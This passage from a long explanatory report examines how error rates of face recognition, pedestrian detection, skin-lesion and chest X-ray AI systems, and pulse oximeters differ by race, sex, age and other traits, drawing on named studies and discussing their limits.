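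At a setting of 0.8, which police have used, nearly all the false positives among Black volunteers were for women. The rate for Black men was 0.4%, so the combined figure of 5.5% describes neither sex well. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the software missed 17% of true matches for Black men, compared with 2% for Asian volunteers. Overall, the share of true matches it found fell from 99.0% to 91.9%.

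The 0.04% for white volunteers corresponds to about one false match in roughly 1,600 searches, so the true ratio between the false match rates for Black and white volunteers could be much higher or lower than the 137 the table implies. But the difference of about 5 percentage points is too large to be chance. The photographs were better than many that police have to use. Most faces were sharp and close to the camera, though the lighting varied.

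In a police search of this kind, the person in the photograph is unknown. A false match directly harms someone else, a person in the database who may become a suspect in a stranger's crime. False matches have contributed to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States. When a shop compares customers with pictures of suspected thieves, a false match first harms the customer.

The National Physical Laboratory calculated whose pictures would come up as the top false match. With no threshold and equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 20% of these people and white men 13%; an equal share would be about 17%. With a threshold of 0.7, the figures were 37% and 4%. A threshold reduces false matches for every group, but the remaining ones are less evenly spread.

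Real searches do not include equal numbers of people from each group. The laboratory therefore recalculated the shares as if each group were searched in proportion to its arrests, using the same balanced database.

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of top false matches at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
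| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Black women's share falls from 37% to 9% because police would rarely search for them, but 9% is still about nine times their share of arrests. Asian men's share rises to 27%. The laboratory concludes that the choice of whom to search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm does, so a police force could change who is wrongly suspected without changing its software.

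### What might cause the gaps

Grother and colleagues did not try to explain their results, and companies rarely disclose their training data, so the evidence on causes is indirect. The two kinds of error are best treated separately, because a cause of missed matches may have little to do with false matches.

Lighting and camera position mainly cause missed matches. A camera set for pale skin can underexpose dark skin, and one set for dark skin can overexpose pale skin. NIST adds that a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall and very short people at an angle, which makes them harder to match. The contrast between mugshots and border photographs supports this explanation. Police take mugshots with a setup designed for all skin colours, and Black people had the fewest misses in those photographs. The researchers warn that the time between photographs may also have differed between groups.

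False positives also differ between groups in good portraits, so poor lighting cannot explain most of them. Several Chinese algorithms had low false positive rates on East Asian faces that many other algorithms confused, so much of the similarity must come from how the software represents these faces rather than from people in the group looking more alike. This is the strongest evidence that training data matters, since Chinese developers probably train on more East Asian faces. A 2011 study had already found that Western algorithms did better on white faces and East Asian algorithms on East Asian ones.

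The photographs contain enough information to tell the people apart, so this part of the gap is not what Chen and colleagues call noise. A developer with other data or another training method can use that information. According to NIST, developers have had little reason to try, because they have not trained their algorithms to equalise false positives and NIST has ranked algorithms mainly on how low their miss rates are.

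Training a system on equal numbers of photographs from each group may not be enough to make it equally accurate for all of them. The Federation of American Scientists describes the BUPT-Balancedface collection, which had equal numbers of African, Asian, Indian and white faces. Researchers later found that the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the frame. In some experiments, networks trained on balanced data still had different error rates for men and women, and some less balanced collections gave fairer results.

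The gap between women and men is harder to explain. It appears across most algorithms and sets of photographs, so the developer's country is not the main reason. Training data may have contained few images of women. In Labeled Faces in the Wild, an influential early collection of news photographs, 77.5% of the images showed men. Hair may also contribute, because long hair can cover part of the face, and styles may vary more within one sex than the other. The British results make a general explanation harder. Black women had far more false positives than Black men, but among Asian volunteers, men had more than women, though that difference could have been due to chance.

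Poor image quality can cause false positives. Grother shows that software can give high similarity scores to pictures of different people when a picture is reduced to 32 by 24 pixels. Blurred faces have few distinguishing details, so two may match because both are blurred. NIST considers it unsettled whether poor pictures widen or narrow the gaps between demographic groups. Its tests did not include surveillance footage, which investigators often depend on.

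The false positive rate also depends on who is in the database. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) estimates the rate for one group by multiplying its chance of falsely matching a person from each group by the number of such people in the database, then adding the results. In an example from NIST's 2025 explanation, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software wrongly matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons, two men once in ten million, and a woman with a man never. A search for a woman then has about an 18% chance of a false match, and a search for a man 0.8%. If half of the 100,000 people were women, the chance for a woman would rise to 39% with no change to the software. The make-up of the database cannot explain the British result, because that database was balanced. But where police have recorded one group more heavily, that group's larger share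 of the database adds to whatever gap the software already has.

### Whether the same people are hard to recognise

These averages don't show how errors are spread within a group. Biometrics specialists describe hard-to-recognise people using animal names from 1998 work on speech by George Doddington and colleagues. Goats match their own records poorly and cause false negatives, while lambs and wolves match other people too well and cause false positives. *How Unique Is a Face* points out that a system's measured accuracy depends on how many of each type a test includes.

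If a person is a goat for every algorithm, the difficulty lies in the face, and changing suppliers will not help. Otherwise, it comes from a particular product or set of pictures. Early studies usually tested a single algorithm on a single dataset. *Biometric zoos* (Teli, Beveridge and colleagues, 2011) examined whether the categories carry over to other algorithms and datasets. In the iris tests in *The Biometric Menagerie*, a person's category changed with the system's settings, and the paper cites the same result for a second collection of images. Although these results are for irises rather than faces, they are a reason not to assume that being a goat is a permanent trait.

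The National Physical Laboratory's figures for one algorithm give some evidence that certain Black women were more likely than others to be falsely matched. The laboratory ran about ten false-match searches for each volunteer and published a standard error for each group's rate, which shows how far chance could have moved it. If all 60 Black women had had the same 9.9% risk in every search, the standard error would have been about 1.2 percentage points, but the published figure is 2.6.

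The larger figure implies that false matches were concentrated on some of the women. It would fit, for instance, a group in which 13 women matched a stranger in 45% of their searches and the other 47 never did. The real risks surely varied more than that, and this calculation assumes that the laboratory calculated its standard errors person by person. Even so, the software seems to fail repeatedly on some people, as the invented scanner might, rather than occasionally on everyone. The standard errors for missed matches are also larger than they would be if everyone faced the same risk, though by a smaller margin.

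This test is rare in giving information about both groups and individuals. It suggests that being a Black woman raised the risk of a false match without making every Black woman hard to read. It does not show that the affected women had unusual faces, since a wolf's face may be so typical, at least as the software represents it, that many others resemble it. A volunteer may also have worn the same hairstyle or make-up in every picture, in which case some of the difficulty would disappear on another day.

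Whether an algorithm recognises someone can depend more on the photograph than on the person. The ten algorithms in Grother's test recognised him in profile and in shadow, but nine failed to recognise him in another picture, and the tenth ranked him only fifteenth among the possible matches. Age has a more lasting effect. In a search of 1.6 million travellers' photographs, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys whose stored picture had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. It worked best for people aged 30 to 60. Some other algorithms did much better with teenagers, so this difficulty depends partly on the product.

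### Twins and people with facial differences

Identical twins are the clearest case of people whom software confuses because of their faces. *Facial recognition of identical twins* (Paone, Pruitt and colleagues, 2011) tested three commercial products on them, including an earlier one from Cognitec. The problem persisted in the later British test, where the one pair of identical twins got scores as high as those between two pictures of the same person. The software never mistook one twin for the other, but if only one were in a database, a search for the other would probably return the wrong person. The laboratory's published false positive rates exclude comparisons between the twins, which are the most likely to produce a false match.

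Apple gives iPhone owners a similar warning, which Grother quotes. It says the chance that a random stranger can unlock a phone with Face ID is less than one in a million, but higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

Twins also help test whether hard-to-read people and disadvantaged groups are the same. About 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins, compared with 0.5% in West Africa and 0.3% in East Asia. East Asians have fewer identical twins than Europeans but, with many algorithms, far more false positives. Twins are hard to tell apart for a reason unrelated to their social position, and they explain little of the gaps in false positives between regions.

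These tests provide no error rates for people with facial differences, such as scars, paralysis or a condition present from birth. NIST sorts its results by age, sex and region of birth, and the National Physical Laboratory by age, gender and ethnicity. Grother lists injury among the remaining causes of error in 2026, along with very poor pictures, long-term ageing and childhood, but gives no figure for it. The 401 British volunteers, mostly from acting agencies, probably included few people with marked facial differences.

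An unusual face is not necessarily hard to match. The Federation of American Scientists observes that an unusual beard can make a man easier to recognise, as long as he keeps it. A stable scar might also help, while an injury after the licence photograph could cause a false negative. A new photograph would probably help in that case, but not when the software fails to detect a face at all. In the British test, staff marked the position of the eyes by hand in 28 pictures, including some in which the software had not found the eyes, but a person applying for a loan on a phone has nobody to do this for them.

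## Controlled tests of pedestrian detection

Pedestrian detection is a simpler task than face recognition because the software only has to find the people in an image, not tell them apart. It keeps no records of individuals, so it can't misread someone because their history is short. The nearest equivalent of a thin record is a figure that is small, dark or half hidden in the image, and that of an atypical record is a shape that was rare in the training images, such as a person pushing an empty wheelchair.

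### From an image to a miss rate

A detector is usually a neural network trained on photographs in which people have drawn a box around each pedestrian. Given a new image, the network proposes many boxes, each with a label such as "person" or "car" and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a second step filters out the surplus ones. Researchers then compare the remaining boxes with boxes drawn by hand. The usual measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU):

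IoU = area covered by both boxes / area covered by either box

Suppose a pedestrian fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the left. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.6. Most tests count a pedestrian as found if the IoU is at least 0.5. This pedestrian would count as found in those tests, but as missed in a stricter test that requires 0.75. The miss rate is the share of pedestrians in the test who have no matching box.

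The miss rate also depends on the threshold for the confidence score. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested a small general-purpose detector, YOLOv12-S, on European street scenes. It missed 6% of pedestrians with no threshold, 31% at a threshold of 0.5 and 62% at 0.75. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms, and Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake point out in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* that a car can also cause an accident by braking suddenly for a pedestrian who isn't there. Researchers cannot easily sort these false alarms by demographic group, because there is no real person whose age or skin colour they could record. Comparisons between groups therefore cover mainly misses, whereas the largest gaps in face recognition were in false positives.

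### Early tests on skin tone and age

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern tested eight versions of two standard detectors on American street scenes. They sorted pedestrians into lighter and darker skin tones and left out everyone whose box was smaller than 10,000 pixels, because annotators could not agree on the skin tone of smaller figures. They measured average precision, which combines misses and false alarms over all confidence thresholds. At a strict overlap threshold (IoU of 0.75), the average score was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but placed the boxes less exactly around darker-skinned people.

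The test set included only 100 darker-skinned people, 15 of them at night. Wilson and colleagues calculated that their estimate for this group could be off by 17 percentage points, and that confirming a true gap of 5 points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned people and 12,000 lighter-skinned ones. They argued that the pattern was probably not due to chance because it recurred across models and in the larger training set. Excluding partly hidden people did not shrink the gap. The abstract of *ICON²* (2023) criticizes tests of this kind more generally for lacking a consistent way to separate skin tone from other differences between the pictures.

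Much of the reaction at the time concerned the choice of detectors. Georgia Tech, where the researchers worked, acknowledged that they could not examine the car industry's models and training data because these are not public. In The Drive's *Racist Self-Driving Cars Concerns Are (Well-Intentioned) Clickbait*, the consultant Courtney Ehrlichman argued that driverless cars do not need to identify skin colour and that most also carry lidar and radar, which cannot detect it. The use of lidar and radar is a good reason not to apply the result directly to cars on the road. Her first argument is weaker, because software that never classifies skin colour can still have trouble detecting a dark figure against a dark background.

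*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) compared published results from 33 detection methods, most of which predate today's neural networks. The 24 most accurate methods all missed children more often than adults, on average 1.4 times as often, a difference of about 7 percentage points (the paper prints "0.07 percentage points", but the ratio shows that 0.07 is a fraction). Differences between women and men were small and not statistically significant.

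All 24 methods were tested on the same pictures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 24 independent results would be. Only about 41 of the 589 pedestrians (7%) were children, so a few in awkward poses could have raised every method's miss rate for children. The photographs showed city streets but were not taken from a moving car, and Brandão labelled them alone.

### Eight detectors and 591 children

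*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger test of eight neural-network detectors. Four were general detectors, which look for many kinds of object, and four were built for pedestrians. The 8,311 images came from four collections of European and American street scenes. Two annotators labelled pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible, which produced 20,115 labels for age and 16,070 for gender. The 3,513 labels for skin tone already existed.

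On average, the detectors missed children 20.14 percentage points more often than adults. For the run shown in the table, Li and colleagues used all 591 children and a random four-fifths of the 19,524 adults. The ratios are calculated from their figures.

| Detector | Type | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | General | 5% | 26% | 21 | 5.0 |
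| Cascade R-CNN | General | 5% | 27% | 21 | 5.2 |
| YOLOX | General | 13% | 42% | 30 | 3.3 |
| RetinaNet | General | 14% | 44% | 30 | 3.1 |
| MGAN | Pedestrian | 33% | 47% | 13 | 1.4 |
| ALFNet | Pedestrian | 36% | 53% | 17 | 1.5 |
| CSP | Pedestrian | 38% | 50% | 13 | 1.3 |
| PRNet | Pedestrian | 44% | 61% | 17 | 1.4 |

A carmaker that chose the detector with the smallest gap or lowest ratio between child and adult miss rates would pick one that misses about half of all children. The two detectors that miss the fewest children have the highest ratios. Brandão found the same conflict in 2019. The most accurate method missed children almost twice as often as adults but still detected more children than the next-best method.

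Women went undetected only 1.19 percentage points more often than men overall. The difference appears mainly at night, when six of the eight detectors missed significantly more women. Li and colleagues did not establish why.

The age gap also grew in the dark, from 22.45 points by day to 25.48 at night. This increase could be chance, because the night images include only 68 children. Rain made detection worse for everyone but left the average age gap almost unchanged, at about 21 points. Three of the pedestrian-specific detectors no longer had a statistically significant age gap in the rain, which Li and colleagues read as a slight improvement in fairness. But every miss rate they report for children in the rain is a multiple of 5%, so the sample was probably about 20 children, too few to show much.

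### How the skin-tone gap disappeared

The first version of this study, from August 2023, reported that detectors missed 38.58% of darker-skinned people and 31.05% of lighter-skinned people, a gap of 7.52 points. Trade and general news sites repeated the finding, including IoT World Today in *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children*. Later versions reported a gap of 0.44 points in the opposite direction, with detectors missing 30.15% of lighter-skinned people and 29.71% of darker-skinned people. The study appeared in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* in 2025 as *Bias behind the Wheel*.

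The tables in the two versions show where the gap came from. The later figures quoted here are for dry weather only, and the averages for the other six detectors are calculated from the individual results.

| Miss rate | First version, lighter skin | First version, darker skin | Later version, lighter skin | Later version, darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 8.1% | 38.8% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
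| RetinaNet | 10.8% | 38.8% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Other six, average | 38.3% | 38.5% | 32.2% | 33.3% |

Two detectors produced the whole gap. In the first version, both missed exactly 38.78% of darker-skinned people, which would be a strange coincidence for two different models. Leaving out the wet-weather pictures cannot explain the fall to below 4%, because in the later version both detectors missed only 2 to 5% of darker-skinned people at every level of image contrast. The miss rates for children also changed between versions for all four general detectors but stayed identical for the four pedestrian-specific detectors. Most likely, Li and colleagues found a mistake in how they had run or scored the general detectors and redid that part.

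The earlier result has persisted despite the correction. Pathiraja and colleagues cite the study as evidence that detectors are more likely to miss people with darker skin. The introduction to one of the revised versions still reports a significant bias by skin tone, although the next sentence reports that the difference is not large.

The near-zero average also combines small differences in both directions. In dry weather, all four general detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, by 0.7 to 2.7 points, and all four pedestrian-specific detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, by 0.9 to 4.0 points. Only two of the eight differences were statistically significant.

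The evidence on skin tone is also narrower than two separate studies would suggest, because Li and colleagues reused labels that Wilson and colleagues had collected from online workers for their training set. These labels cover 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people. All the pictures come from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. Everyone in them was close enough to the camera for a stranger to judge their skin tone, so neither study can show how detectors perform on darker-skinned people who are far away.

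Simulation avoids some of these limits by letting researchers vary a pedestrian's demographic group and the image quality independently, which street photographs do not allow. Pathiraja and colleagues used a driving simulator to change a pedestrian's skin tone, gender or body size while controlling the fog and the distance from the car. They report that skin tone and body size affected DETR, a newer type of detector, and that the size of the effect depended on who else was in the scene. However, the study used only ten types of simulated pedestrian, and a detector trained on photographs may respond differently to computer graphics.

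### Small figures and rare training examples

Children might be harder to detect because they are small in the image or because the training data contain few of them. Size certainly matters. A 1.1-metre child standing 10 metres from the camera appears as tall as a 1.7-metre adult standing more than 15 metres away. Li and colleagues found that bounding boxes tended to be smaller for children than for adults, and smaller for missed pedestrians than for detected ones. A 50-pixel minimum excludes the smallest figures but does not make the remaining children as large as the remaining adults.

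The rarity of children in the data is also a plausible explanation. Children made up 3% of the people with age labels in this test and 7% in Brandão's. Brandão notes that many children are at school when researchers take street pictures, and that children run, play and bend down more than adults. If a crouching child appears only once or twice in the training data, Feldman's theory predicts that a model that does not fit its most unusual examples will miss the next crouching child.

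To check whether the imbalance between adults and children could have produced their result, Li and colleagues removed up to 80% of the adults at random. The age gap stayed about the same. However, they removed the adults from the test images, not the training images. A random sample of adults should have the same miss rate as the full set, so the check provides little evidence about whether the gap arises because children are rare in the training images. A better test would match each child with an adult of the same height in pixels. If the gap vanished, better cameras would help more than adding pictures of children.

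For skin tone, Wilson and colleagues did change the training. Their training images contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned ones. When they tripled the weight given to each darker-skinned person, strict average precision rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people. Some of the gap therefore came from the original weighting, but most of it remained.

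Khoshkdahan and colleagues provide the best evidence that body shape matters apart from size. They tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities and classified each person's pose from marked joint positions. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors' miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with straight, parallel legs than for people with bent or spread legs. It was 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from behind, which is worrying because people crossing the road usually appear side-on. These differences remained when the researchers included only pedestrians taller than 110 pixels.

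Rarity does not explain these results well. Three quarters of the pedestrians had straight elbows, yet the detectors missed them more often than people with bent elbows. People seen from behind were the least common of the three orientations and the easiest to detect. These shares come from the test images, not the training images, but both sets are mostly ordinary street scenes. A bent elbow may make a walking person easier to distinguish from a post.

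The average miss rate rose by 21.1 percentage points when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, compared with 12.2 points for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 4.7 for part of the head. This probably makes children even harder to detect, because a parked car that hides an adult's legs can hide most of a child. Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not record age or any other demographic group, so they could not test this.

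### Wheelchairs, canes and walkers

Most large driving datasets put all pedestrians in one category, so researchers cannot use their labels to calculate a miss rate for wheelchair users. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) presents a dataset made for this purpose, with more than 28,000 images of people in a Montreal car park. The researchers trained seven detectors to distinguish nine categories of pedestrian. The table gives the best average precision any detector reached for each of five categories, at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5.

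| Category | Best average precision |
|---|---|
| Person in a wheelchair with someone pushing, as a group | 98% |
| Person in a self-propelled wheelchair | 89% |
| Pedestrian without a mobility aid | 66% |
| Person pushing an empty wheelchair | 61% |
| Person using a cane | 27% |

Wheelchair users were thus easier to detect than people on foot once the training data included them. An uncommon shape can help detection if the software has learned it, just as an unusual beard can help face recognition. The results don't show how an ordinary detector performs with little or no training on wheelchairs, which is the main concern.

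The figure for canes exaggerates the danger because it includes cases where the detector found a cane user but labelled them as a pedestrian without an aid. This mistake was common, and a car would brake for a pedestrian with either label. The label could still matter if the car has to estimate how long the person needs to cross the road.

The people in the dataset were graduate student volunteers, none of whom needed a mobility aid. They took turns using three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes while a camera on a four-metre pole recorded them. The categories cover none of the less common ways of moving, such as propelling a wheelchair backwards, an example from the inclusive-design researcher Jutta Treviranus.

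Liu and colleagues also tested software that follows each person from one video frame to the next. A car needs this to predict where people will go, because a single picture does not show their speed. In a clip from a recording that had also supplied training images, the best tracking score for cane users was above 60%. In a clip from a recording kept out of the training data, no method reached 10% for cane users, people resting on a walker or people pushing an empty wheelchair. The best scores for people in wheelchairs were above 40% in both clips. What the software learned about wheelchairs apparently carried over to another recording, but much of what it learned about canes did not.

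### From a missed box to a collision

A wrong label can be dangerous even when a car has detected something. Pathiraja and colleagues cite the 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Its software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and changed its prediction of her path as it did so. The paths of people who walk slowly, stop often or move unevenly may be harder to predict for a similar reason, but a test on still images cannot measure this.

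Brandão points out that a car approaching a pedestrian takes many pictures and may detect in one frame the person it missed in another. Miss rates on single images therefore don't show how many people a car would hit. If a detector misses 26% of children in each frame and the misses are independent, it will miss a child in ten successive frames about once in 700,000 cases. If it always misses the same children, because of a costume or a crouching pose, it will miss 26% of children in all ten frames. The real rate must lie between these two figures.

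All the detectors in these tests used ordinary camera images, while many driverless cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Because lidar does not depend on visible colour, it should reduce any disadvantage due to dark skin or dark clothing. It may not help children as much, since a small body reflects fewer pulses than a large one. Brandão warns that lidar data can also underrepresent some groups. Pathiraja and colleagues note that some cars rely on cameras alone.

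Comparing the actual danger to children and adults would require the number of collisions for each group and how often each crosses in front of the cars. A group that detectors miss twice as often could still have fewer collisions if its members rarely walk near traffic, or more if they tend to step out suddenly from between parked cars.

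## Tests of diagnostic systems across patient groups

A diagnostic program often has only one image or a short description of a patient, whereas a car's cameras record the same pedestrian many times. The program's errors are also harder to count, because researchers must first establish who was ill. For skin lesions, they can use a biopsy. For chest X-rays, most studies rely on the radiologist's original report, and for medical advice from a language model there may be no agreed right answer.

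### Skin cancer on light and dark skin

*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) tested three programs that classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. The 656 photographs came from Stanford's clinics, and every lesion had a biopsy result. The researchers tried to match each lesion on dark skin with one on light skin that had the same diagnosis, from a patient of the same sex and similar age. They used the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin, and counted types I and II as light and types V and VI as dark.

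These programs had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.94 in earlier tests, but only 0.56 to 0.67 on the Stanford photographs. DeepDerm missed 31% of cancers on light skin and 77% on dark skin, while ModelDerm missed 59% and 88%. The third program, trained on an image collection called HAM10000, classified most lesions as benign on all skin tones because its threshold did not suit the new pictures. The test included only 49 cancers on light skin and 48 on dark skin, but the gaps for DeepDerm and ModelDerm are still unlikely to be due to chance.

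The study also covers uncommon diseases. An earlier version, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2021), reports each program's AUC with and without diseases that have an incidence below 1 in 10,000.

| Program | All diseases, light skin | All diseases, dark skin | Common diseases, light skin | Common diseases, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
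| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM10000 model | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

ModelDerm ranked common diseases about equally well on light and dark skin, so its poorer performance on dark skin seems to have come from uncommon diseases. For the other two programs, most of the gap remained among common diseases. Their developers had trained them mainly on white patients, whereas ModelDerm's training data included many Asian patients. Each AUC in the table could be off by about 0.1, so the comparison is only suggestive.

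Most of the overall fall in accuracy came from factors other than skin tone and disease rarity, since the AUCs were only 0.64 to 0.75 even for common diseases on light skin. Doctors rarely biopsy an obviously harmless lesion, so the collection contained many ambiguous ones. The HAM10000 model was also trained on magnified images but tested on ordinary clinic photographs.

Poor photography is unlikely to explain the skin-tone gap. Three dermatologists rated the pictures and found no significant difference in quality between those of light and dark skin. But they excluded 13 poor pictures, and even a sharp photograph may not show redness on dark skin.

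When the researchers retrained two of the programs on the Stanford photographs, the gap closed. DeepDerm's AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the HAM10000 model's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. The gap was therefore not what Chen and colleagues call noise, because the pictures of dark skin contained information that the original programs had not learned to use. Training methods designed to equalise performance across groups did not help without the new pictures. The new training and test pictures came from the same collection, so the retrained programs might not do as well at another clinic.

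Dermatologists who judged the same photographs missed 28% of cancers on light skin and 41% on dark skin. Developers often use such judgments as training labels, so a program can learn the doctors' errors.

### Unfamiliar diseases in recent skin tests

Public collections of skin images still contain few pictures of dark skin. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) combines more than 1.1 million images, of which 5.8% show dark skin and 3.0% show children. Many rare diseases appear in very few pictures. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a 2025 review of 18 studies, reports an overall AUC of about 0.88 but lower accuracy on darker skin. Accuracy also fell substantially in community clinics and on smartphone pictures, so it depends on setting and image quality as well as skin tone.

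In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of skin tone and unfamiliar disease. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers in each category, averaged over the categories. A model trained on benign and cancerous skin growths scored 0.62 on familiar types. It scored 0.21 when sorting images mostly of other conditions, such as eczema and infections, into seven categories, where guessing would score 0.14. Two models trained on a wider range of skin images fell less, from 0.52 to about 0.35. The gap between the best and worst skin-tone groups was 0.10 to 0.18, and the worst group was the lightest for one model and the darkest for another.

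Kunwor and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar disease matters more than skin tone. This is plausible, but a gap of 10 to 18 percentage points between skin-tone groups still matters to a patient. They also compare results from a task with two possible answers to results from a task with seven. Each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test pictures, so chance alone would produce some difference between the best and worst groups.

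The two explanations are compatible, since a patient with an uncommon disease and dark skin may face both problems. Kunwor and colleagues measured the skin-tone gap on Daneshjou and colleagues' image collection, and *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, a 2026 test of phone apps, used 102 images from the same collection, so more evidence will have to come from new images. The Fitzpatrick scale is also a crude measure for this purpose, because it describes how skin reacts to sunlight rather than how dark it is.

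### Missed disease on chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, used 707,626 images from 129,819 patients to train models that decide whether an X-ray shows any disease. They compared how often the models classified ill patients as healthy across patient groups. They call this error a false positive for the label "no finding", but it is usually called a missed disease, or a false negative.

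In the only collection that recorded race and insurance, the models missed disease more often in women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. They generally missed it even more often in people who belonged to two of these groups. In another collection, the models missed disease most often in men and people over 80, although the estimate for the over-80s is based on very few patients. The study did not measure how unusual each patient's X-ray or illness was.

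Groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that noise alone cannot explain this, because noisier images should increase both kinds of error. A simpler explanation is that the models gave these groups lower disease scores overall, so fewer of their members crossed the threshold, whether or not they were ill.

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) object that disease rates differ between the groups. In one collection, 7% of X-rays from white women over 40 showed no disease, compared with 21% of those from Black women under 40. A model that learns this pattern will tend to rate younger patients as healthier, and a single threshold will then miss more of those who are ill.

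Their second objection concerns the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports. If radiologists at a hospital overlook illness more often in Black patients, the data will list some ill Black patients as healthy. A model then counts as wrong when it detects illness in these patients and as right when it repeats the radiologists' mistakes, so a fair model could look biased or a biased one fair. Bernhardt and colleagues argue only that this test cannot settle whether the models are fair, and do not claim that they are.

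A much larger comparison supports the threshold explanation. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals that record race. No model had a significant difference in AUC between race groups at either hospital. However, false positive rates differed significantly between race groups in 107 models at one hospital, by a median of 12 percentage points, and in 54 models at the other, by a median of 6 points. The group with the fewest false positives also tended to have the most missed disease.

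On these X-rays, the models seem to rank ill patients above healthy ones about equally well in each race group, so no group as a whole appears harder to read. In Blattner and Nelson's credit data, by contrast, scores ranked minority applicants less accurately than other applicants. The X-ray finding is limited because the models share test patients and the labels could be wrong. Good ranking also does not help an ill patient who scores just below the threshold.

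### Age, race and sex as shortcuts

A model may score groups differently because it uses a shortcut, a pattern that helps on average but has no medical basis. If enlarged hearts are more common in older patients, for example, a model can improve its accuracy by raising the score of any X-ray that shows signs of age. It will then be more likely to miss an enlarged heart in a young patient, whose combination of age and illness is unusual in the data. Shortcuts are therefore one way a group difference and an atypical record can combine to cause an error.

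Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for such shortcuts in 3,456 models trained on X-rays from a Boston hospital. They kept each model's internal description of an image fixed and trained an extra layer to predict the patient's age, race or sex from it. Models for which these predictions were more accurate also had larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease. For the "no finding" task, the correlation was 0.82 for age and 0.81 for sex and race combined. The largest gaps, between age groups, reached 30 percentage points. These correlations are what one would expect if the models used demographic information in their diagnoses, but they do not prove that the models did so.

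Several training methods that remove shortcuts closed the gaps on X-rays from Boston with little loss of overall accuracy, but the improvement often didn't carry over to X-rays from other hospitals. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of a disease label and a demographic characteristic. In five of them, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was weak. Models whose image descriptions contained the least demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals. In some tests, closing the gap in missed disease also made calibration less equal between groups, much as calibration and balance conflict in credit scoring.

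Vision-language models learn from X-rays paired with written reports, without a separate list of diseases for each image. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compares such a model with board-certified radiologists. The model had larger gaps between groups than the radiologists did, and it missed disease more often in Black, female and younger patients. On the Boston X-rays, its miss rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points. The comparison with radiologists partly answers the objection about labels, because a wrong label affects both the radiologists' and the model's scores. But the groups with more missed disease again had fewer false alarms, so the threshold probably explains part of the gap.

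### Pulse oximeters

An X-ray model can work from an accurate image, but some instruments give a wrong reading before any model runs. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. The ratio in which blood absorbs the two depends on how much oxygen it carries, and the device converts that ratio into a percentage. Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, also absorbs light, so a device calibrated mainly on light-skinned volunteers can overestimate oxygen levels in people with dark skin.

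*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with laboratory tests of arterial blood. Among patients with a reassuring reading of 92 to 96%, the true oxygen level was dangerously low (below 88%) in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients. Most Black patients with such readings did not have a dangerously low level. The study sorted patients by race, which is only a rough guide to skin colour.

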